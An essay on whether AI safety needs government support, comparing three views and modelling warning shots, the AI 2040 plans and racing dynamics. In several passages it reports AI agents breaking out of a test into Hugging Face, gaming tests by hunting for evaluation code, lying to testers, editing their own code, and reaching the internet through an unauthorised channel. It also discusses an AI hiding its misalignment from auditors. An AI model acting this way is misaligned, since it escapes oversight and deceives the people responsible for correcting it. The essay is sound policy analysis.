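# Does AI safety need governments, and would they respond adequately after a warning?

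## Three views on whether AI safety needs governments

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in unintended ways. Most of this work happens at the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some people who take the dangers seriously think governments have little to add. Others think the work will fail without governments, but disagree about when, or whether, governments will help.

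The technical core of AI safety is alignment, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), describes as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to do the task it was set, from value alignment, whether it keeps to broad principles, such as honesty, when its instructions conflict or the situation is unlike anything in its training. Engineers can't check for either by reading the code, because nobody wrote the behaviour into it; developers train a model by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. So they also monitor what a model does and read the reasoning it writes on the way to an answer, though Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this reasoning less and less as its models improve.

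Although all of that looks like a job for engineers, a state can supply things that a company can't or won't. Here, "government support" means money, testing, standards, enforcement, security, or agreements with other states. In 2023, for example, the British government put £100 million into a taskforce that grew into its AI Safety Institute. The US Commerce Department runs a centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in 2026), that tests advanced models. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 also gives the government 30 days to review a frontier model before release, if the developer agrees. Small Wars Journal (2026), which describes the order, also reports that the Treasury is to lead a security clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and decides which to fix first.

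Standards and enforcement are easier to see in Europe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Herbosch explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act made this incident reportable, but he warns that the duty to report may not cover future incidents. The European Commission's AI Office followed with enforcement, demanding detailed information from OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents during such tests, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The European duty is binding and backed by a legal penalty, while the American review is voluntary.

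ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists a partnership on AI safety testing that the United States and Britain announced in April 2024 and a Singapore–UK agreement from the same year. Each is between two friendly countries. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in the summer of 2026 to open a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the Washington think tank Brookings reports, but that forum is only for discussion.

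### Warning events and adequate responses

Much of the argument about governments depends on what people expect to happen after a warning event. A warning event, or "warning shot", makes a larger danger evident while there is still time to prevent it. It may hurt nobody or kill thousands, as long as the danger it reveals is much worse. The time for prevention ends at the point of no return, after which no government action could stop the catastrophe. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the American lawmakers behind three state laws wrote that AI agents had been scheming to cheat on tests and hacking real companies, and that this "should serve as a warning shot to us all".

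Whether an event counts as a warning shot must depend on what a careful observer could learn from it, not on how the public and politicians reacted. If only events that changed people's minds counted, warnings would always work by definition, and no case could test the claim that they work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a clear warning may never come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI able to kill everyone would not bungle the attempt and leave people a chance to switch it off. Any disaster that people survived would therefore come from a much weaker system, and people could easily see it as evidence of some other problem. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might respond that the real danger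 was always bad people, and that they must now hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics.

An adequate response to a warning reduces the larger danger in time, and the reduction lasts. Repairing the damage isn't enough, and even a very large response can be inadequate. Suppose an AI agent gets loose during a test and cuts off power to a city of two million people for four days. Within a month, the legislature votes $50 billion to harden the grid, prosecutors charge the developer's managers, the army sets up a new cyber command, and every utility in the country has to take its control systems off the internet. These measures make the grid much harder to attack. But nobody has found out why the agent ignored its instructions, and nobody has stopped the developer or its rivals from training a stronger one by the same method. The next agent may cause harm in a way that doesn't involve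 the grid. A two-page rule against training stronger agents until outside testers understood the failure would have cost far less and would have been aimed at the larger danger.

Klonick (2026) raised a similar worry before the end of July, very soon after the Hugging Face break-in. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* warns that self-serving hype about the incident steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. She and Yudkowsky both think a government can respond to a scare with the wrong measures, but they would presumably disagree about the right ones, because she doesn't think the lesson of the breach is that an AI went rogue.

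### The views and their holders

The division between the views goes back to a post Soares published in October 2022. He had been telling people since early 2021 that pandemic policy was a practice run for AI, and he thought governments had failed it. He still called the claim that "we never needed government support anyway" defensible. He was much more critical of people who say that AI safety does need governments and that governments will start acting sensibly after a warning shot. He wrote that they need to argue why sensible advice would have so much more influence in 2041 than it had in 2021. He thought any such argument deserved the same suspicion as someone's certainty that their own party will soon be popular, take power and carry out its programme.

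The not-needed view, which Soares found defensible, is that AI safety can succeed without government support. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, comes closest to this view among people near power. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down and asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that they could discuss how. Sacks answered in a Bloomberg interview, reported in Chinese in 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), that making your own product safe is a basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be haggling over it. He said that if they needed to slow down, they should do it themselves. He thinks product liability should discipline the companies, not an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI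 to slow down*.

It is hard to find anyone who holds this view in its pure form. Even Sacks would accept transparency and audit standards if the auditors were truly independent, and product liability itself depends on a state's courts. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, thinks existing cyber laws are probably sufficient. Yet some weeks earlier he wanted the law to make companies publicly report attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. He stopped short of backing a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or shut down a model during a loss of control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin (2026)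 reports in *Sam Altman*, but it doesn't follow that he thinks this will be enough.

The after-a-warning view is that AI safety needs government support and will get enough of it only after a warning event. Its clearest holder is the unnamed head of a leading AI company, who privately told Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that governments won't step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive regards this as the best case, because the alternative is that governments stay out and a bigger, perhaps irreversible, disaster comes later. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* gives the fullest version of Russell's account, and NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* shows that he had told the story in New Delhi some months before.

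Russell himself holds the needed-now view, that AI safety needs government support before any warning event and that this support is worth seeking now. He told NDTV that governments should look at the risks now and set an acceptable level for each kind. In remarks that Fortune (2026) carried, he said that letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth was "a total dereliction of duty". A group of former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI leaders took the same position on 27 March 2026 in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). A former British defence secretary goes further in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, finds it grim that people hope for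 a disaster, and thinks they don't need to. He expects politicians to act once they understand the danger, because they would die with everybody else.

Staff at the frontier developers have asked for something narrower. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 of them, including some senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem, in which everyone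 might prefer a slower race but whoever slows first loses. Pachocki, writing in September, wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority and companies' voluntary safety commitments to become "widely mandated safety bars". Russell and The Elders made their appeals before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the staff and Pachocki made theirs after it, so we can't tell what they would have asked for without a scare.

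The third view, needed-but-not-coming, is that AI safety needs government support and will probably not get enough, even after a warning event. This is closest to what Soares believed in 2022. It is a forecast, so a person can hold it and still ask governments for help, as Soares did. Three years after his post, he and Yudkowsky were urging the world's nations to halt frontier AI development and telling readers not to sit praying for "a minor catastrophe that wakes people up".

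### Whether support is needed, and whether it will come

People often confuse whether AI safety needs government support with whether governments will provide it. If every government had bungled its pandemic policy, that would be a reason to doubt that they will help with AI, but it would have no bearing on whether engineers can manage without that help. People can easily go from "they won't help" to "we'll be fine on our own" because the alternative is so unpleasant. Others make the reverse mistake of concluding that governments will surely step in because companies can't slow down alone.

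The antitrust dispute of September 2026 shows that whether AI safety needs governments is a separate question from whether they would respond adequately. Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They disagreed about whether government support was necessary, even though a waiver is a very small form of support that mostly requires the government to hold back. AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the bid as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Meanwhile, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down, basing their complaint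 on the companies' own public statements. Neither the administration's response nor the lawsuit shows that Amodei was wrong to think the waiver necessary.

The need for governments is also a matter of degree. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misaligned AI depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he has written that the risk could fall to 7% given political will for international coordination and serious investment in safety. On an estimate like his, government support lowers the risk, and whether AI safety needs that support depends on how much risk one is willing to accept.

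Whether the support comes depends partly on timing. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a standard account in political science, describes three largely independent streams in government. The first is problems, which officials notice when an indicator worsens or something crashes. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and revise for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. The third is politics, which includes the public mood, elections, changes of staff and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the three meet, usually because an advocate has been waiting to attach a favourite proposal to a new problem, and for a short time a new rule can pass. Kingdon called this a policy window. It closes when attention moves on, when the people in office change, or when people feel the problem has been dealt with. A warning event adds to the stream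 of problems and may affect the politics, but specialists still have to draft the proposal.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that a minor AI disaster could lead governments to ban superintelligence, provided that people inside those governments had a ban ready. They compare this to the United States toppling the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some US officials had already wanted to topple it, and the attacks gave them the occasion. An AI disaster could also help pass whatever other policies people had ready. So even someone who expects nothing from governments before a disaster has a reason to draft bills beforehand.

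## What each view commits its holder to

Each of these views combines several beliefs, and someone can easily be right about one and wrong about another. Separating the beliefs lets us say what evidence would count against each.

### Managing without governments

Someone who takes the dangers of AI seriously but thinks AI safety can do without government support has to believe that companies can solve the technical problem with the money and time they are willing to spend on it, and that competition doesn't force them to cut safety. They also have to believe that somebody can contain the developers who neglect safety, and that governments at least don't get in the way.

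The clearest evidence against the technical belief would be safety teams that kept failing. Anthropic has published a plan in which researchers audit a model during training, look for the cause of any misalignment they find, rewind the training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. That is a sensible stopping rule if the audits catch the failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, doubts that audits always would. He points out in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that a clever enough AI might notice it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. A long run of successful fixes would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

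Kokotajlo also worries about time, because researchers would probably have to halt or restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, and safety work takes computing time as well as money. He thinks human researchers working alone might not solve alignment in ten years, though a billion trustworthy human-level AIs might help them finish in a few. He thinks alignment is probably possible, but not as quickly as a race between companies would require. An optimist who rejects his timetable has to offer another one and explain why companies would keep to it.

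If a developer dropped a safety measure because its rivals had never adopted it, that would count against the belief about competition. A simple model of a race predicts this, because each company gains by skimping a little on safety when the others do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, divide the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrate on technical approaches to the first two. That focus is reasonable for engineers, but a race between companies is a structural risk, so their work could succeed completely without ending the race.

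As for containment, suppose three careful companies build safe systems and a careless fourth is close behind. In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were something like six months ahead of China. With a similar lead, the careful companies would have about half a year to make the fourth company's system harmless, and they have no power to inspect, fine or stop anyone. They could sell defensive tools and keep their research secret. Sabotaging the rival's data centre would be a crime, and doing so across a border might start a war. If a careless developer reached the frontier and the careful ones did not contain it, it would be hard to keep believing that companies can handle this by themselves.

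The antitrust dispute of September 2026 has already cast some doubt on the belief that governments won't obstruct the plan. An unfriendly government could also do far more than refuse a waiver. The US government has strong powers over AI firms through export controls and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry in the name of national defence. A government that used them to rush a company would disrupt the plan as surely as one that banned companies from discussing safety.

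People who say AI safety doesn't need governments may have different reasons. Some think AI is safe by default. They can drop most of the list above, because even a careless developer would end up with a safe system. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi collects objections to a government-led slowdown, including this view that the market can handle alignment and everything has been fine so far. Misbehaviour that got worse as models became more capable, and that survived the ordinary fixes, would refute it. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't go that far, but it makes it harder to claim that everything has been fine. The journalist Timothy B. Lee instead rejects such plans because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. If he is right, both companies and governments have much less to do.

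Others think the danger is real and the companies will deal with it. This version is the most demanding because it depends on all four beliefs. Some would settle for a little government help, such as an antitrust waiver, courts that enforce liability, or protection against foreign spies. Strictly speaking, they do think AI safety needs governments, but only for a few things. They have to explain why governments would reliably provide this help when companies ask for it. The Trump administration's reply to the antitrust request weakens their case.

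### Waiting for a warning

Anyone who expects adequate help after a warning event is predicting a sequence. A warning comes (W). It comes in time (T), so that governments can still act before the point of no return. Officials read it correctly (R), they choose the right measures (M), and the measures last (L). The chance of the whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, in which the upright bar means "given":

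P(adequate response) = P(W) × P(T | W) × P(R | W, T) × P(M | W, T, R) × P(L | W, T, R, M)

As an illustration, if the five steps had probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, multiplying them would give the whole sequence a probability of about 7%, even though four of the steps are more likely than not. For the sequence to reach 50%, each step would need a probability of about 0.87.

The belief that a warning will come is hard to disprove early enough to be useful. A year without a warning doesn't rule out one the next year, and only a catastrophe that came without warning would decisively disprove the belief.

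Timing is easier to check, because we can compare how long governments take with how long they have. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, co-author Eli Lifland estimated that the time between an AI that can automate coding and an AI capable of taking over would be about one year if companies race and about six under the joint slowdown. Suppose a scare comes when AI can first automate coding, and a legislature needs two years to respond with a binding rule. The rule would arrive about a year too late in a race, but with about four years to spare under the slowdown.

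Whether officials would read a warning correctly is more disputable. *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists events that people used to say would count as warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic lied to the researchers testing them, and a system built by the company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the world did nothing in response. They also grant that these systems were weak and that nobody knows whether the AIs were being deceptive or only acting out the role of a rogue AI. So it isn't clear that ignoring these signs was a misreading. It would be much more damaging if officials blamed a clear warning on something else.

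Even if officials read the warning correctly, they may pass something that doesn't address the larger danger, like the $50 billion for the power grid in the earlier example. Or they may pass the right measure and fail to keep it in force. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2040, uses arms control as his precedent in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but the last of them was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

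With AI, a lapse could be worse than a return to the starting point. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much about ten times as fast. On that guess, if a slowdown collapsed after several years of continued data centre building, the new race would be much faster than the old one. He and his co-authors therefore want each side to be able to destroy the data centres the other builds under the deal.

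### What preparation and repetition can change

Preparation helps most with the choice of measures, which is the weakest step in the example and so has the most room to improve. Raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the result to 14%. If explaining the danger in advance also raised the chance of a correct reading from 0.6 to 0.8, the result would be about 19%.

Preparation can also turn a warning that would have come too late into a timely one. The slowdown in AI 2040 depends on equipment that lets each country check what the other's data centres are doing, which Alexander says would take one to two years to have ready. If engineers begin only after the warning, the policy window may close before they finish. But preparation can only help so much, because the warning might still never come or come too late. Even if officials were certain to read it correctly, choose well and stick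 to their choice, the probability in the example would be only 42%.

A fair objection to multiplying these factors is that they are correlated. A government that understands a warning is probably also better at responding to it. Suppose that governments are equally likely to be capable or inept. Capable ones read a warning correctly with probability 0.9, then choose the right measures with probability 0.7, then make them last with probability 0.9. For inept ones, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are still 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, but the overall chance is now about 12% instead of 7%, because most of the governments that get past the first of these steps are capable. The formula allows for this, since every factor is conditional on the ones before it. But people who build long chains of this kind often estimate each number as though it stood alone, which makes almost any outcome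 look improbable.

Correlation can also work the other way, because people are more likely to dismiss early warnings. These tend to come from weak systems, whereas a system powerful enough to frighten everybody may leave very little time to respond.

The hopeful reply is that several warnings may come, and governments need to respond well only once. In the original example, a warning, if it comes, has about a 10% chance of leading to an adequate response. If governments got three independent chances to respond whenever they would otherwise have got one, the overall chance of an adequate response would rise from 7% to 19%. In the example with capable and inept governments, it would be 26%. But even ten warnings would raise that to only about 37%, because an inept government would fail to respond adequately to nearly all of them. These figures also assume that the timing of each warning is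 independent of the others, which is optimistic.

Each failure is also evidence that the government is inept. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely to be capable or inept should, on these numbers, put the chance that it is capable at 40% after one wasted warning and 23% after three. Their confidence that the next warning will prompt an adequate response should therefore fall after each failure.

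Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that repeated alarms make matters worse. They describe a "Lemoine effect", named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that the company's chatbot was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the same concern is then hard to raise again even when the technology has caught up. This seems plausible for odd things that chatbots say, but less obvious for incidents that do real damage, where a second incident might make the first harder to dismiss.

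### Acting before a warning

People who want immediate government support have to believe that the present evidence is good enough to act on, that governments will sometimes act without waiting for a disaster, and that early rules do less harm than delay.

How much evidence is enough depends on the measure. A lawmaker needs only a reasonable suspicion to make companies report what they are training, but would need to be far surer to halt the training. If the worrying behaviour seen so far turned out to be role-play and went away as models improved, the case for drastic measures would weaken most, while the case for reporting would mostly survive. It is also a problem that specialists who agree about the danger disagree about what to ask for. Soares would shut frontier development down, while Kokotajlo would slow it and keep going.

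Someone can believe that governments will act without a disaster and not be very optimistic. Lifland puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% if companies race and 72% under a verified slowdown. On those figures, each percentage point of probability that campaigners shift from the race to the slowdown lowers the overall risk of takeover by almost half a point. So a campaign can be worth running even if it will probably fail. Kokotajlo made a similar point to Axios, in a remark thezvi quotes, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good". He and his co-authors put the odds of their plan, or something like it, at 5–20% according to 80,000 Hours, and at 3–15% in the supplement that Hamamoto summarises.

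Seeking government support before a disaster makes sense only if there is some chance of getting it. A person who thinks that only disasters move governments can therefore justify seeking it early only as groundwork. Whatever they call their view, it is the after-a-warning view if they expect governments to respond well to the disaster, and the needed-but-not-coming view if they expect the response to fail. Plenty of campaigners probably say "governments must act now" while privately expecting nothing until something terrible happens, and they should ask how good their chain of probabilities is. If a government adopted a binding rule on expert advice, without a disaster first, that would be evidence against the belief that only disasters move governments.

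The belief that early rules do less harm than delay is the hardest of these to test, because nobody sees the harm that a rule prevented. Alexander supports a slowdown but still calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". He worries that if the slowdown goes on too long, the deal might collapse, China or the United States might train a military AI on the roughly 1.5% of chips that inspectors never find, or training might become cheap enough for a university to do in secret. A long slowdown would also postpone whatever AI could do about pandemics or nuclear war. Séb Krier, who comments on AI policy, worries that a state could greatly expand its power in the name of transparency.

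A common argument for acting early is that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, while a catastrophe may be impossible to undo. This is true, though companies and agencies grow up around rules and then defend them. Another common fear is that American rules would give China the lead. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress and would slow down too. He now regrets that AI 2040 includes no important domestic regulation before the deal with China. If Chinese developers sped ahead after American developers slowed down, he would be wrong about China, and early rules would look much more dangerous.

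### Plans for different amounts of political will

Government help is a matter of degree. Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post "Plans A, B, C, and D" ties both his plans and his risk estimates to how much political will there turns out to be. He is also one of six people who wrote AI 2040, which uses the same letters for the main ways the United States might respond. Hamamoto gives the authors' estimates. The chances of avoiding a takeover are Lifland's and assume that the attempt begins in early 2029. The odds that each plan happens are the range across five authors, including Greenblatt.

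| Plan | What happens | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 25% | 25–50% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety, without domestic regulation | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+ | The US buys time with domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| B | The US sabotages China's programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
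| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | 72% | 3–15% |

Another option, Plan S, would shut down frontier development indefinitely. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect such a deal to collapse into another race within a decade or so.

These figures are the opinions of the people who designed the plan that scores best. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The estimates also differ widely. Under Plan D, Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at 45% and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%. Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts it at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, the lead author, put it at roughly 70%. If Greenblatt is right, a company that slowed down voluntarily would remove a lot of the danger before any government acted, whereas Kokotajlo and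 Larsen think most of the danger would remain.

Plans C and D describe a world without much government support. Someone who thinks companies suffice has to explain why even Greenblatt, the most optimistic author about Plan D, puts the chance of disaster under it at 45%. But the authors don't think governments can remove the danger. Their individual estimates of the chance of takeover under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, well above the 7% that Greenblatt has elsewhere called possible with enough political will.

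More political will doesn't always mean more safety. Plan B would take a huge amount of it, but the paper rates Plan B significantly worse than Plan A, even if a government carries it out well, because of the risk of war. The paper also raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

All five authors who gave odds think Plan D is most likely. Their forecast for Plan A is therefore close to the needed-but-not-coming view, yet they spent a year on the proposal. Greenblatt's reason is that a partial or clumsy version would still help, since verification and strong transparency "suffices to go pretty far". Soares doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

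### Money and careers

A donor who thinks AI safety doesn't need governments should fund technical research and security at AI companies, and a young researcher who agrees should probably work at one. Neither has much reason to fund or work on policy, except to stop governments from interfering. If they are wrong, they will have lost years in which other people might have been drafting laws.

Someone who is waiting for a warning has more to fund: draft bills, equipment that verifies what data centres are doing, and investigators who can quickly establish what an AI did and why. They also need people to take government jobs well before the event, because agencies can't train experts quickly. It might make sense to hold some money back for the policy window. But Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and if he is roughly right, a donor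 who waits for the perfect moment may leave much of that money unspent.

People who want support now would spend money on campaigns and legislation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo proposes fairly modest measures: limits on how much computing power companies use for research, tracking of chips, protection for whistleblowers and more AI expertise inside government. He also wants hardware engineers to start work on verification devices. Most of this would also be useful to people who expect governments to act only after a warning. The two groups would disagree mainly about whether to spend money persuading politicians before a warning occurs.

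A pessimist about governments should look for safety work that needs very little political will. In *Ten people on the inside*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagines an AI company that claims to care about the risks but does little about them, and that employs about ten people who are really concerned about misalignment. He thinks researchers should plan for this because, if powerful AI comes soon, there may be no more political will than that. A donor who shares this pessimism should fund safety techniques that a handful of staff could apply without slowing the company down much. The view also gives those ten people a reason to stay at the company, even though many of their friends would tell them to leave.

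### Whether anyone should welcome harm

If governments will act only after a disaster, it can seem better for one to come soon. The executive who told Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case had something like this in mind. A crude calculation even supports the idea. In the illustration above, a warning, if it comes, has about a 10% chance of leading to an adequate response. If everybody would otherwise die, that chance seems worth a few thousand lives.

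But the benefit in the calculation comes from the information, not from the deaths, and a warning event needn't hurt anyone. If a company catches its AI trying to break out, stops it and publishes everything, officials can learn as much about the danger as they would from a disaster that killed people. So a person who hopes for a warning should hope for that kind, and should support laws that make companies disclose their near misses. Officials might ignore a near miss and be frightened only by deaths. Someone who believes this has to admit that a disaster could have some good effects, as people admit about wars that led to better medicine.

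Admitting it gives nobody a reason to cause a disaster or let one happen. On the same numbers, nine disasters in ten would kill people and still not lead to an adequate response. Some would make things worse, for instance by persuading a government to sabotage its rivals or race harder. If people found out that safety advocates had stood by and let a disaster happen, the public would have good reason to ignore them from then on. And if no warning ever comes, that may be because AI was safe all along, so it would be strange to be disappointed.

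## What AI companies have done for safety without being made to

The view that AI safety does not need governments has evidence to support it, because companies developed many of the techniques that make AI models behave well, and no law required them to. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Anthropic later extended it by having a model criticise its own answers against a written list of principles.

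Companies can also see things that outsiders can't. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning its models had written during training. The company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code became more common over one training run, and that the training then reinforced them. An inspector who saw only the break-in could not have traced it to that run.

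Companies also have a commercial reason to make AI obedient, since a customer who asks an agent to repair a program doesn't want it to delete the test that the program keeps failing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a subtler commercial pressure, the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, but something similar happened in September 2026. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Altman called it "a great idea" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*) and promised to do the same.

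But customers and recruits reward only what they can see. A model that behaved well in ordinary use but badly in a rare situation nobody had tested would sell as well as one that behaved well in both. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

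Liability might cover some of what customers miss. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Insurers could add to the pressure by charging careless developers more. This works for harms that a company can pay for, but it works less well when the damage would exceed what the company and its insurer own, and not at all when nobody would survive to sue. For example, if a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $500 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion because it can't lose more than it owns.

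Safety teams, like Shlegeris's ten concerned employees, could do a lot of good if they had techniques ready that were easy to adopt and somebody listened to them. In late May 2026 an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't know that the message board existed. They had the affected system rebuilt and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face, even though some of OpenAI's staff had seen the problem more than a month earlier.

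### A race between two teams

The standard argument that competition will defeat these voluntary efforts comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

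A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both choose total safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9), while its rival's falls to about 0.4. The rival then has the same reason to cut its own safety.

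To find where this stops, consider a very small cut, ε. It raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is less than en. Here s is one half. The chance of a disaster is 50%, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, which is half of what both would have had if neither had cut anything.

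What the teams know about each other changes the result. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, so a narrow lead leaves very little room for caution. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
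|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The model has no government, though a reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding one. As a crude version, suppose a regulator could stop both teams from choosing a safety level below 0.9 in the example with a 50% chance of disaster. Each would then choose exactly 0.9, which would cut the chance of disaster to 10% and raise each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.45. So both teams should want the rule, even though either would break it if it could get away with it. They could reach the same result by private agreement, but only if each could check what the other was doing.

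### How much of the model fits

Safety does slow developers down. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% on average to the computing needed for parts of its training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Developers publish test scores, so they also know roughly how good their rivals are. The model's safest case is the one in which developers don't know even their own capabilities. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was effectively the situation in 2013, but it no longer is.

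A dispute from early 2026 resembles the model. The US government asked Anthropic to remove its safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, the administration cancelled its contract, and OpenAI took the contract up, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic is suing the US government for blacklisting it* reports. OpenAI said its contract kept similar limits, so this may not have been a simple case of a less careful company winning. But other developers will have noticed that Anthropic lost its contract after refusing. Amodei said the government had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards, which is a problem for any plan that relies on governments not interfering.

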